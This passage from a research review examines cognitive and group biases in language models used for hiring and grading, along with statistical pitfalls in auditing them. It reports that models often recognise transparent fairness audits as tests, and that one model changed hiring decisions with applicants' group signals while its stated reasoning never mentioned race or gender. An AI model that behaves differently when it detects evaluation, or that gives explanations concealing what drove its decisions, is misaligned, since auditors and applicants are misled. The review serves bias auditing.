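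These percentages do not show how often the presentation changed a decision, because the score has no control version, such as one that gives both surgeons' success rates. A model that picked a surgeon at random would look biased half the time. The study gives better evidence of what makes the effects larger or smaller. Adding detail to the prompt reduced the influence of vivid examples by up to 14.9 per cent, but increased the tendency to blame people's character for their behaviour by up to 8.8 per cent.

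### Anchoring and position in current models

The evidence on the newest models is thinner but more favourable. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on factual quantities. Each prompt contained a number 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low. Some prompts attributed it to a random-number generator and others to a reliable source. The measure is

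anchoring index = ln(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / ln(high number / low number)

An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means the estimates followed it completely. If the true value is 600, the two numbers are 900 and 400. A model that answers 630 after seeing 900 and 570 after seeing 400 has an index of 0.12.

With random numbers, the index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.04 for the open model gpt-oss-120b. It was 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, whose estimates therefore followed a number labeled as random in the prompt.

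The good results may not carry over to hiring. A model doesn't need the anchor when it can recall the answer, and in preliminary checks GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could recall so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for those two models. But a model cannot recall how well an applicant would do in a job. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when confident, even if wrong, and were swayed by them when unsure, even if right. Judgments about borderline applicants may therefore be more open to anchoring than questions of fact.

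Anchors can also affect a model without changing its answer. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) calculated the probability a model gave to each possible answer, from 0 to 100 per cent, and used these probabilities to compare its average answer after a high anchor and after a low one. The average moved towards the anchor in most of the six small, older models.

Jhang also tested for status quo and default effects by asking models how likely it was that one of two options was better for someone. The prompts stated that the current or preselected option had been assigned at random and that switching was free. No model showed a confirmed effect. An independent adviser's recommendation moved every model's answers by more than 5 percentage points, so the test could detect an influence of that size, but it does not rule out a small status quo effect.

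Reasoning before answering did not reduce these effects on average in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), which gave 30 of Malberg's test cases to seven models. The study compared reasoning models from four families, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with versions that did not reason. The added influence moved the reasoning models' answers an average of 3 per cent of the scale further than the others', but the difference was not significant. Anchoring persisted in every model and shifted answers by an average of 16 per cent of the scale.

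Kraishan did not find that longer reasoning reduced the effects. However, GPT-5.1 wrote only about 117 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning whatever the limit, and Kraishan tested each effect with only five cases. In Huang's tests of yes-or-no questions, by contrast, reasoning cut Sonnet 4.5's pull towards "no" from 0.91 to about 0.21, and GPT-5.6-Luna's pull towards the affirmative answer from 0.42 to 0.22.

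Kraishan also reports that framing effects ran opposite to the human direction in all seven models, although Malberg's team had found the human direction in earlier models. The models may have changed, but the discrepancy may also come from the formulas. Malberg's team subtracts the second answer from the control answer, while Kraishan subtracts in the opposite order and uses the same direction parameter k. Unless Kraishan adjusted its value, some effects in the human direction would appear reversed. This problem does not affect the comparison between reasoning and other models, which uses only the size of each shift.

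Position effects are now small in some tests. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the average preference for the first option was 2.1 percentage points, and 82.7 per cent of model-question pairs produced the same answer in all 33 trials. GPT-5-mini was an exception. Its answers shifted 15.8 points towards the first option in one answer format and 23.3 points towards the last in another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found a far stronger preference for early positions in people than in most of the models it tested.

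*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' preference for early options grew as the list got longer, in tests with up to 160 options. The preference persisted when the researchers numbered the options backwards, so it was caused by the order of the options rather than by their low numbers. An employer who asks a model to choose from 160 applicants therefore cannot rely on a test of position bias that used only two.

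### Earlier scores and users' messages

Companies increasingly use LLMs to grade other models' output, and an earlier grade often stays in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts contained only the text. In others, the researchers told the model that the text was a revision, and in some of these they also included an attempt number and a previous score, which they had drawn at random from below the pass mark.

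Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the previous score was present. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's pass rate fell by 14 percentage points, while Llama-3.1-8B's scores hardly changed. In a separate test on a company's own data, the researchers supplied a wrong label as the earlier verdict, and about 10 per cent of previously correct judgments changed to match it.

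In a few cases examined more closely, adding the previous score had a marked effect, but changing its value made little difference. The models may have responded mainly to being told that the text had failed before. That may not be anchoring in the strict sense, where a lower number should pull the score down further. Employers face a similar risk either way, because if a screening tool passes an applicant's first-round score to a second model, the second model's assessment is not independent of the first.

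Users can also introduce bias through what they write. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, placed a message from a user before Malberg's tests. The message either was neutral or expressed one of nine human biases, such as undue optimism about a plan. A third condition had no message. The total effect of a biased message then splits into two parts:

biased − none = (neutral − none) + (biased − neutral)

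Llama-3.1-8B's average bias was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. Having any message added 0.086, and the biased content reduced that by 0.035. Without the neutral condition, researchers would have attributed the net increase of 0.051 to the user's bias. Average bias was higher after a biased message than with no message in six of the eight models, none of them recent. A message that expressed a particular bias was no more likely to produce that bias in the model than any other.

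These averages ignore the direction of each effect, as did the average on which Malberg's random program scored 0.54. Part of the increase may therefore have occurred because the models became more erratic in conversation, not more biased.

### What counts as the right answer

Thorstad requires researchers to show that a response is unreasonable, and some of these tests do not clearly do so. A researcher can learn something about a student from a summer internship, even if the prompt does not say how it went. An earlier low score is evidence about a text unless the judge knows that the score is random, and Kapetanovic's team did not tell the models that it was. Jhang's random numbers and defaults avoid this problem.

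In another of Knipper's examples, the task is to say which of two people is a therapist and which is an electrician, given that one wears overalls and the other wears office clothes. Choosing the person in office clothes as the therapist counts as bias, but clothes are evidence of occupation, so this could be a sensible guess. In a further example, taking a certain 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average counts as bias, though a cautious person could reasonably do the same.

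*FramingQA* (2026) tests questions that contain a false assumption, such as asking why an applicant failed a course that she passed. The false assumption changes the content of the question, not just its wording, and the right response is to correct it. An auditor can check the answer against the facts, whereas most framing tests can only show that two answers conflict. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) does not combine its tests into one score, because their standards of correctness differ in this way.

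Requiring consistency also does not determine which answer a model should give. GPT-4 would have passed BiasBuster's framing test by admitting either 37.5 or 78 per cent of students under both questions. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that correcting a cognitive bias always involves such a choice, so a corrected model is not neutral. They also doubt that removing these biases is generally desirable, for reasons much like Gigerenzer's. Their doubts are a good reason to examine each effect separately, but they do not justify a decision about a student that depends on whether the question contains "admit" or "reject".

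Many shifts in models' answers have no human counterpart. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". No familiar human bias predicts this. To call a shift human-like, an auditor needs to show that it is larger than the noise floor, that it keeps the same direction across many cases, and that people shift in that direction too. GPT-5-mini's position effect fails the second condition because its direction depended on the answer format. Such a shift is ordinary inconsistency, but it can lead to an applicant's rejection just as easily as a human-like bias can.

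Models may also use order to break ties. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that models' choices were easier to predict when a model that always took the first option, or always the second, was counted as indifferent between the two. Tie-breaking cannot explain why the models tested by Roy and colleagues sometimes passed over the better résumé. When *On Psychology of AI* (2025) offered models two candidates with the same traits listed in a different order, Claude refused every time to choose. A model that has to choose between equal applicants could do so by position without lowering the quality of the hires. But if the employer's software always lists applicants alphabetically, the same people will win the ties each time.

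## Testing whether presentation changes the group gap

To test whether a change in wording, order or answer format helps one group more than another, an auditor has to submit every group's version of an application under every presentation. Changing only the names measures the group gap under one presentation, and changing only the wording measures how much wording matters on average, so neither audit shows whether the gap depends on presentation.

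### Two groups and two wordings

Suppose an employer rewords its instructions to a model, and group A's approval rate rises from 60 to 70 per cent. Group B, which started at 58 per cent, might gain the same 10 points or fewer.

| Group | Original wording | New wording | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| B, if it gains as much | 58% | 68% | 10 points |
| B, if it gains less | 58% | 60% | 2 points |

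If B rises to 68 per cent, the wording affects everyone's chances but the group gap stays at 2 points. If B rises only to 60 per cent, the gap grows to 10 points. Statisticians call the change in the gap an interaction:

interaction = (A₂ − B₂) − (A₁ − B₁)

Here A₁ and B₁ are the approval rates under the original wording, and A₂ and B₂ are the rates under the new wording. If B gains less, the interaction is 10 − 2, or 8 points. Subtracting B's gain from A's gain also gives 8 points. The wording therefore changes the group gap exactly when its effect depends on the applicant's group.

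Whether presentation widens or narrows the group gap can depend on whether the auditor measures the gap in percentage points or log-odds. Suppose a change in presentation raises group A's approval rate from 60 to 97 per cent and group B's from 50 to 92 per cent. The gap halves from 10 percentage points to 5, but in log-odds it grows from 0.41 to 1.03. Both calculations are correct, so an auditor should choose one measure before seeing the results and publish all four approval rates.

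A change in the gap between wordings (an interaction) is also harder to detect than the gap itself. If the auditor measures the gap under each of two wordings independently and with equal precision, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is twice that of their average. Detecting a change as large as the average gap therefore takes about four times as many cases as detecting the average gap.

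Testing whether the wording changes the gap requires comparing the two gaps directly, because a gap can be significant under only one wording even when there is no evidence that the wording matters. For example, if the gap is 3 points under one wording and 2 under the other, each with a margin of error of 2.5, only the 3-point gap is significant. Yet the difference between them is 1 point with a margin of error of about 3.5, which is no evidence of a change.

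In salary experiments by Keita and colleagues, a man's name, title and pronouns significantly raised the salary estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert. Those counts do not show that the role changed the effect. In their larger experiment, changing the role widened the overall gender gap in some models and narrowed it in others.

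### When the order creates the gap

Suppose a model has to choose one of four candidates. It ignores their names, but picks the first in the list 34 per cent of the time and each of the others 22 per cent of the time. Every list contains two candidates from group A and two from group B.

If an A candidate always comes first, the average A candidate wins 28 per cent of the time, halfway between 34 and 22, and the average B candidate wins 22 per cent. The impact ratio is 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold, even though the model has no preference for either group.

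An auditor can prevent this by rotating the candidates so that each group appears equally often in each position in the list. Candidates from both groups then win 25 per cent of the time. This correctly shows that names have no effect, but B candidates will still be chosen less often if the employer's own software usually lists A candidates first. The auditor also needs to check the order in real lists.

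Averaging over the rotations can hide an interaction between group and position. In the table below, the second model gives A candidates a larger advantage for coming first than B candidates. An A candidate in first place wins 40 per cent of the time and the others win 20 per cent each, while a B candidate in first place wins 28 per cent of the time and the others win 24 per cent each.

| Model | Gap when A is first | Gap when B is first | Average gap |
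|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores names | 6 points for A | 6 points for B | None |
| Rewards A more for coming first | 10 points for A | 2 points for B | 4 points for A |

An auditor who calculated only the 4-point average would not know that the size of the bias depends on the order. Rotating the order lets the auditor measure this interaction, but only if they also calculate the gap for each order.

### Asking the opposite question

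An employer can ask a model whether to approve an applicant or whether to reject her. To test whether such a reversal changes group bias, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, define a measure that works with any existing bias score:

framing disparity = bias under the positive wording − bias under the negative wording

A model can have a framing disparity of zero and still be biased, if it is equally biased under both wordings. Its average bias can also be misleadingly small. If a model favours women by 0.25 under one wording and men by 0.25 under the other, the average is zero, but the framing disparity is 0.5 in size. An auditor therefore needs to report the bias under each wording.

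Lim and colleagues tested eight downloadable models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One of their three tests used the ambiguous questions from *BBQ*, where the right answer is "unknown". For example, a man and a woman stay behind after a party, and the model is asked either who acted calmly or who acted irrationally.

On average, the bias was twice as large under the negative wording. The framing disparity, which is the score under the positive wording minus the score under the negative wording, was greatest for disability. On a scale from −100 to 100, Llama-3.2-3b's bias on the disability questions was −13.3 under the positive wording, which means it leaned against the stereotype, and 28.1 under the negative wording, a disparity of −41.4. For race, the disparities ranged from −0.3 to −12.2. Larger models were also affected. Llama-3.3-70b's bias on the disability questions was −0.8 under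 the positive wording and 38.2 under the negative wording.

A disparity on these questions can arise without any change in how strongly the model's guesses lean towards the stereotype. Suppose three-quarters of a model's guesses always fit the stereotype. If it guesses on 10 per cent of questions, 7.5 per cent of its answers fit the stereotype and 2.5 per cent go against it, so the score is 5. If the negative wording makes it guess on 40 per cent, the score is 30 − 10, or 20. This kind of disparity might not occur in hiring, where the model has to answer yes or no.

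The second test used provocative questions that assume a stereotype. All eight models gave harmful replies more often under the positive wording, by 0.9 to 5.4 percentage points. One model explained at length why people without mental illness are useful, but objected to the premise when asked why people with mental illness are never useful. The stereotype may be harder to detect when it is phrased as a compliment to the other group.

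The test closest to an employer's decision reused the scenarios by Tamkin and colleagues, with the question worded either positively (whether to grant something) or negatively (whether to deny it). Gemma-3-12b favoured non-binary people over men by 0.215 in log-odds under the positive wording, but favoured men by 0.247 under the negative wording. If men got a favourable decision half the time under both wordings, non-binary people would get one about 55 per cent of the time under the positive wording and 44 per cent under the negative. A general tendency to answer "no" does not explain the reversal, because shifting both groups' log-odds equally would not change the gap between them.

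These results are good evidence that a group-bias score can depend on how the question is put, but some of the changes altered more than the wording. In one pair about a security clearance, the positive version refers to the applicant's good character references and the negative version to poor ones. The claim that men are logical is also not equivalent to the claim that women are emotional. Every group received both versions, so the comparison between groups is still fair, but the gap may have changed because of the different facts rather than the framing.

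The published confidence intervals are also too narrow to be reliable. For one disparity of 5.38 points in harmful replies, the interval is 5.19 to 5.34, which excludes the estimate. The interval for Llama-3.2-3b's disability result is less than half a point wide, although with 778 questions, chance alone could move the result by several points. A disparity of 41 points is still far too large to be due to chance, but chance may explain some of the smaller ones.

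### Ratings and rankings

The answer format can matter as much as the question's wording. Lukk's benchmark, FairFund-Bench, contains 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education from fictional people with White, Black, Hispanic or Asian names. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals together, or divided $10,000 among them.

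When the models rated one appeal at a time, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When they ranked appeals, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White claimants. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places lower, which was not quite statistically significant, and Black claimants showed no clear difference.

The gap therefore clearly reversed direction only for Asian claimants. All these gaps are small, and a disadvantage of 0.067 places means losing one place in about fifteen rankings. But two auditors could still test the same models and reach opposite conclusions about who benefits.

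Lukk argues that differences in format can explain why earlier audits disagreed, but this can't be the whole explanation, because audits with the same format also disagree. Of the audits Lukk lists as rating one applicant at a time, the one by Gaebler and colleagues found an advantage for women and minorities, while three others found a disadvantage.

Two formats can also produce similar gaps for one characteristic but different gaps for another. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés hinted at the applicant's ethnicity and gender through languages, hobbies and volunteering. The models either compared each résumé with a version without these details or scored it on its own. Under both formats, résumés with Chinese and Caucasian markers generally did better than those with Indian and Malay markers. When the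 models scored résumés separately, those with male markers ranked higher than those with female markers in all four ethnic groups, but in direct comparisons, Indian and Malay women ranked higher than the men.

Tan and colleagues also asked the models for a short explanation before the answer. The average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in direct comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in scoring. The gap shrank for some models and grew for others, with no significant overall trend. Hobbies can also reflect a person's skills, so the gaps may not come entirely from ethnicity or gender.

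### New facts are not a new frame

FairFund-Bench also varies what Lukk calls the "causal framing" of an appeal. In one example, someone cannot pay the rent after losing the use of a car. Depending on the version, the car was damaged in an accident, broke down after the owner ignored engine trouble, or was damaged when the owner drove drunk. Another version adds that the drunk driver has started counselling.

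These versions describe different events, whereas a framing effect in psychology requires the same facts in different words. A model that gives less money to a drunk driver may be too harsh, but it isn't inconsistent in the way it would be if its answer depended on whether the prompt said "fund" or "refuse".

The facts had much larger effects than the names. When the models divided money, people whose need had an external cause received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused it. That second group received $691 more than people whose need had a stigmatised cause, such as drinking. Evidence of reform added $795 on average, but this figure was raised by Grok 4.20, which added $3,508. The other thirteen models added about $586 on average.

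These amounts show that the models responded to judgments about blame, much as people do, but they do not measure how far rewording alone would shift a decision or change the gap between groups.

### Does the reversal occur in hiring?

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the group gap also changes direction between rating and ranking in hiring, lending and medical triage. They made 40,726 requests to five newer models, using the same 40 names as Lukk. The models either rated one application from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applications.

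The reversal did not appear in any of the three fields. In the main planned test, the gap between Black and White job applicants differed by 0.01 standard deviations between ratings and rankings (95 per cent interval −0.15 to 0.17). The interval includes a reversal as large as the one in FairFund-Bench, so this test alone cannot rule one out.

Looking at each format separately gives better evidence. The table shows whether the results rule out effects for Black applicants as large as those Lukk found, which were a 0.090-point advantage in ratings and a 0.067-place penalty in rankings.

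| Field | Rating advantage of 0.090 points | Ranking penalty of 0.067 places |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Excluded (estimate 0.047) | Excluded |
| Lending | Excluded (estimate 0.045) | Not excluded |
| Triage | Excluded (estimate 0.003) | Not excluded |

The researchers saw that their original hiring sample was too small to rule out the ranking penalty, and they could rule it out only after adding 3,000 requests. They disclosed the addition and had fixed the margin in advance. The smallest penalties they could reliably detect were 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, so they could easily have missed a penalty of 0.067 places in either.

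Even in hiring, these results do not rule out a smaller reversal, such as a rating advantage of 0.05 points combined with a ranking penalty of 0.04 places. A small rating advantage for Black applicants is plausible, since the estimates for hiring and lending would both be significant without the correction for multiple tests. Also, the 0.067-place penalty in FairFund-Bench was for Asian claimants, while the precise limit in hiring is for Black applicants.

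The null results cover five models and 12 invented applications per field, with names as the only signal of group membership, so they do not rule out bias against a dialect or an openly stated race. When Vohra and Ravikiran repeated part of the experiment with the original charity appeals, both gaps had the same direction as before, but neither was significant. The earlier reversal might therefore depend on something in the appeals, or the new sample may have been too small to tell.

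Other changes to the format made little clear difference. There was no significant group gap when the models returned their decisions through a function call, which is how a model passes an answer to other software. The rating advantage for Black job applicants fell from 0.075 to 0.009 when reasoning was switched on in two models, but the intervals for the two figures overlap.

Position had a clearer effect. The first candidate in a list gained 0.11 places (interval 0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest group effect in any field. The interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero, so the evidence supports calling them comparable but does not show that position matters more.

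The researchers rotated the order of the applicants, so this preference did not distort their group gaps. If an audit always listed White applicants first, the preference could create an apparent racial gap larger than the 0.067 places the researchers were trying to detect.

### A wording effect that disappeared

Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded the rating instructions, and at first the new wording seemed to create a large bias. Applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names 3.43, a gap of 0.42 points. Under the original wording, those with Black names had scored slightly higher.

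The cause was a mistake in the schedule that assigned names to applications for this smaller test. It tended to give Black names to weaker applications, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing different applications. Under the original wording, the applications that now had Black names had already averaged 2.96 and the others 3.39, a difference of 0.43 points.

When the same applications were scored under both wordings, the wording changed the racial gap by −0.01 standard deviations. In a second version of the test, in which every application carried each group's names equally often, the change was 0.01. An audit that is balanced overall can be unbalanced within a subset, so an auditor has to check the balance again before analysing any subset.

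### When the model may not call a tie

FairFund-Bench's ranking task did not allow ties, while Vohra and Ravikiran let models give equal ranks. This could be one reason their results differ, because a model that has to choose between equally good applicants may decide based on the order in which they are listed or on a trivial detail.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested the effect of allowing ties. They wrote résumés for professional jobs in Sydney that were identical except for a section on community activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine downloadable models compared pairs of these résumés.

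When the models had to choose one résumé, they strongly preferred the one that came first. In comparisons with Anglo applicants, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models called a tie in at least 94 per cent of pairs, and the apparent disparity disappeared.

Chen and Xiao call the ratio of 0.39 spurious and attribute it to position and to a preference for résumés with more content. Position alone does not convincingly explain the ratio, because they submitted their pairs in both orders, which should pull both groups' results towards 50 per cent. The models also scored the résumés separately, and the common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100. A forced choice may therefore have magnified a very small preference.

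Such a preference would matter to an employer who has one vacancy and requires the model to pick a winner, but an audit that allows ties would not reveal it. If the employer accepts ties and interviews both applicants, a forced-choice audit would greatly overstate the harm. The audit should use the same rule on ties as the employer.

### Disguising the comparison

A model may also detect that near-identical applications are a test. In a transparent audit, the prompt presents the applications side by side, so the difference in group is obvious. In a disguised audit, the applications also differ in content, and the auditor spreads the group comparison over several prompts. The table shows four lists that Lukk's method would produce from four appeals, numbered 1 to 4.

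| List | First place | Second place | Third place | Fourth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| 2 | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| 4 | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Across the four lists, each group is paired with every appeal once and appears in every position once. A strong appeal or a favourable position therefore helps all groups equally, so a difference between the groups' averages can reveal an effect of the names, even though no single list contains a matched pair.

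Lukk's models divided $10,000 among four people much less equally when the comparison was disguised. In transparent lists, where only the names differed, the median model gave everyone $2,500 in every list that compared races. It divided the money equally in only 2 per cent of the disguised lists. The average difference between White claimants and the other groups was $36 in transparent lists and $121 in disguised ones, where it was about 5 per cent of an equal share. For gender, the average differences were $25 and $102.

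These figures are averages of the size of each model's gap, whichever group it favoured, so they include random variation as well as bias. Equal splitting prevents both. If a model's awards varied with a standard deviation of $500 for reasons unrelated to race, the gap between two groups of 120 awards would average about $50 by chance. Part of the increase from $36 to $121 could therefore be noise, and neither figure is evidence that the models consistently favour one race.

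The models may split the money equally because they detect a fairness test and respond with caution. Lukk also considers that the prompts may resemble bias tests in the training data, or that the models may be right to treat identical appeals equally. The models seldom split the money equally when the appeals differed in the cause of need, which Lukk cites as evidence of special caution about race and gender. But in those lists, the models had a reason to give people different amounts.

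For a better comparison, Vohra and Ravikiran included lists that contained one application under four names from the same group, with only a hobby or neighbourhood changed. The models gave all four applicants the same rank in every such list, as they did when the names suggested four races. Race is therefore not needed to explain why the models treat identical applications equally.

To check whether models recognise an audit, the researchers showed each model a request it had received earlier, in a new session, and asked what the request was for. Some prompts listed possible purposes, including a fairness or bias test, and others let the model answer in its own words. The table shows how often the models called the request a fairness or bias test.

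| Applications in the request | With a list of purposes | In the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, four races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood, one group | 100% | 89% |
| Different, four races | 70% | 2% |
| Different, one group | 74% | 5% |

The models clearly identify transparent audits as artificial, but this has little to do with race, since they were equally likely to call a comparison of hobbies a fairness test. The list of purposes in the multiple-choice question also prompted that answer. The models labelled 74 per cent of the disguised single-group requests as fairness tests when given the list, but rarely did so without it, although these requests did not compare races or genders. Disguise therefore appears to work, but an auditor who used only the multiple-choice question would have concluded that it fails.

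A model's description of a request afterwards does not show that recognition affected its decision. In this study, every transparent list had both near-identical applications and a high rate of recognition, so the study could not separate their effects. Whatever the explanation, if a model ties every application in a transparent audit, the auditor does not learn how it would treat applicants who differ, as real ones do.

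### Who else is on the list

The presentation also includes the other candidates. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) tested for the attraction effect, a human tendency to favour an option after seeing a similar but worse one.

In their nursing example, one candidate has three years' experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, while a second has six years in clinical decisions and three in patient care. The job values both skills equally. The researchers then add a decoy with two years in clinical decisions and five in patient care, making it worse than the first candidate in both. The decoy should not be chosen or affect the choice between the other two, but in most of the six occupations, adding it made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more likely to choose the candidate it resembled.

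They then changed the pronouns. In GPT-3.5, the decoy helped a candidate more when the two shared a gender. GPT-4 showed no significant difference of this kind. Both models are now obsolete, but the experiment clearly shows a group signal changing a cognitive-bias effect. An audit that compared only two candidates at a time could not have found this, because the decoy is a third candidate.

The mix of groups in a list may also affect the gap. In *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), models chose which research articles to cite from lists of articles by men and women. No model showed a significant gender gap when the lists contained equal numbers of each. GPT-4o favoured articles by men when either gender was in the minority, and the size of this preference depended on the make-up of the list.

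Choosing references is very different from choosing employees, and finding no significant gap in balanced lists does not prove that no gap existed. Auditors usually put equal numbers from each group in a list because this makes the comparison simple, but a real shortlist for an engineering job might contain one woman and seven men. An auditor can keep the balanced lists for comparison and add lists with the same mix of applicants that the employer receives.

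## Reducing both kinds of bias

An employer who finds bias in a screening tool usually can't retrain its model, but can change the prompt, remove information from the applications, ask the model the same question several times, or switch models. Which of these works depends partly on the stage of training at which the bias arose.

### What each stage of training contributes

Base models often show little cognitive bias. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared them with versions that had also undergone post-training. One test measured the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing. When people choose between a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, they tend to choose the larger prize. If the chances rise to 80 and 100 per cent, they tend to take the certain $3,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. The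 bias score is the increase in the share of choices for the $3,000 from the first pair of options to the second.

GPT-3 scored 0.00. A successor trained with instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, scored 0.24, and one also trained on human feedback scored 0.67. Instruction tuning raised Mistral's score from 0.03 to 0.29.

The base model's score of zero does not show that it reasoned well. In a related test, GPT-3 nearly always chose the last option, whatever it was. If a model chooses by position, the prizes don't affect its choice, even when one is guaranteed. Post-training may therefore have created the bias, or it may have made the model responsive enough to the question for an existing bias to appear.

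Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate these possibilities by fine-tuning OLMo-7B and T5-11B separately on each model's instruction data. They trained each combination three times and measured 32 cognitive-bias effects. Models had more similar bias scores when they shared a base model than when they shared instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data was not the main source of the biases. A measure of how well a grouping fits, with a maximum of 1, was 0.104 when the researchers grouped the models by base model, 0.028 by instruction data, and 0.014 at random. Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

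The researchers conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. Their results suggest that the base model matters more than the choice of instruction data, but 0.104 still indicates only a loose grouping. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as training text, and the main experiment did not include human feedback, which accompanied the largest certainty effect in the earlier study.

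The two studies are compatible if pretraining determines which biases a model is prone to and post-training makes them appear. On one test of logical reasoning, both base models scored close to zero. After fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50, and most of the models fine-tuned on swapped data kept the direction associated with their base model. An employer concerned about a cognitive bias may therefore gain more from switching to a different base model than to another version of the same one.

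Post-training can reduce a group bias or make it worse. Among the models that Bone and colleagues tested, it reduced racial bias in two and worsened age bias in most. It can also create a bias where there was little before. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found only small group effects in base models, but their instruction-tuned versions favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. The study attributes this contrast partly to the unequal representation of marginalised groups in the training data.

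Training against bias may also work only when the model recognises that a case involves race. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) reports that post-training reduced a model's openly stated racial bias. But in a word-association task, post-training raised the rate at which the model linked "black" rather than "white" with negative words from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent (50 per cent would be neutral). When the prompts included racial names, the rate in post-trained models was 38.5 per cent. The study's explanation is that the models read "black" as a colour unless something in the prompt pointed to race. Some of the 91.4 per cent may therefore reflect the word's negative uses in English rather than attitudes to Black people. If this explanation is right, telling a model to ignore race may do little about signals it doesn't treat as racial, such as dialect.

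### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore race, sex and other protected characteristics. This often reduces group bias in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four such instructions, ranging from a reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With short prompts and real résumés, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four downloadable models they tested.

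They then added a company name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's description, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, although the prompt still contained the instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

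Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding eliminated the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of the candidate's group changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

An instruction can also fail without such details. Hoffstedde and colleagues told five models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and sex and not to infer sex from the name. Women's average advantage fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points on a ten-point scale, which was not a significant change. The study tested only one wording, so another might have worked better.

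Gerszberg and colleagues asked models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion, to give reasons, or to do both. None of these prompts reliably reduced gender bias, and asking for reasons reduced the models' willingness to hire anyone by 15 to 40 per cent. Their bias measure combines p-values, so it reflects the strength of the evidence for a gap as well as its size. The fall in hiring is easier to interpret, but an employer who looked only at the gap between women and men would miss it.

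### Warnings, worked examples and rewritten prompts

A warning about cognitive bias is the equivalent of an anti-discrimination instruction. Echterhoff and colleagues added "Be mindful to not be biased by cognitive bias" to the admissions prompts in BiasBuster. They also tried adding a worked example of good behaviour, one of bad behaviour, or one of each. In their third method, selfhelp, the model first rewrites the prompt so that a reviewer would not be biased, then answers the new version.

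The table shows how these remedies affected two gaps: the difference in admission rates between asking "would you admit?" and asking "would you reject?", and the difference between the shares of women and men whom the model called good at maths. All figures are in percentage points, regardless of the gap's direction.

| Remedy | GPT-3.5 framing gap | GPT-3.5 gender gap | GPT-4 framing gap | GPT-4 gender gap |
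|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 8.5 | 40.5 | 2.0 |
| Warning | 3.5 | 15.5 | 47.0 | 1.5 |
| One example | 9.5 | 0.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| A good and a bad example | 3.0 | 0.0 | 57.0 | 1.5 |
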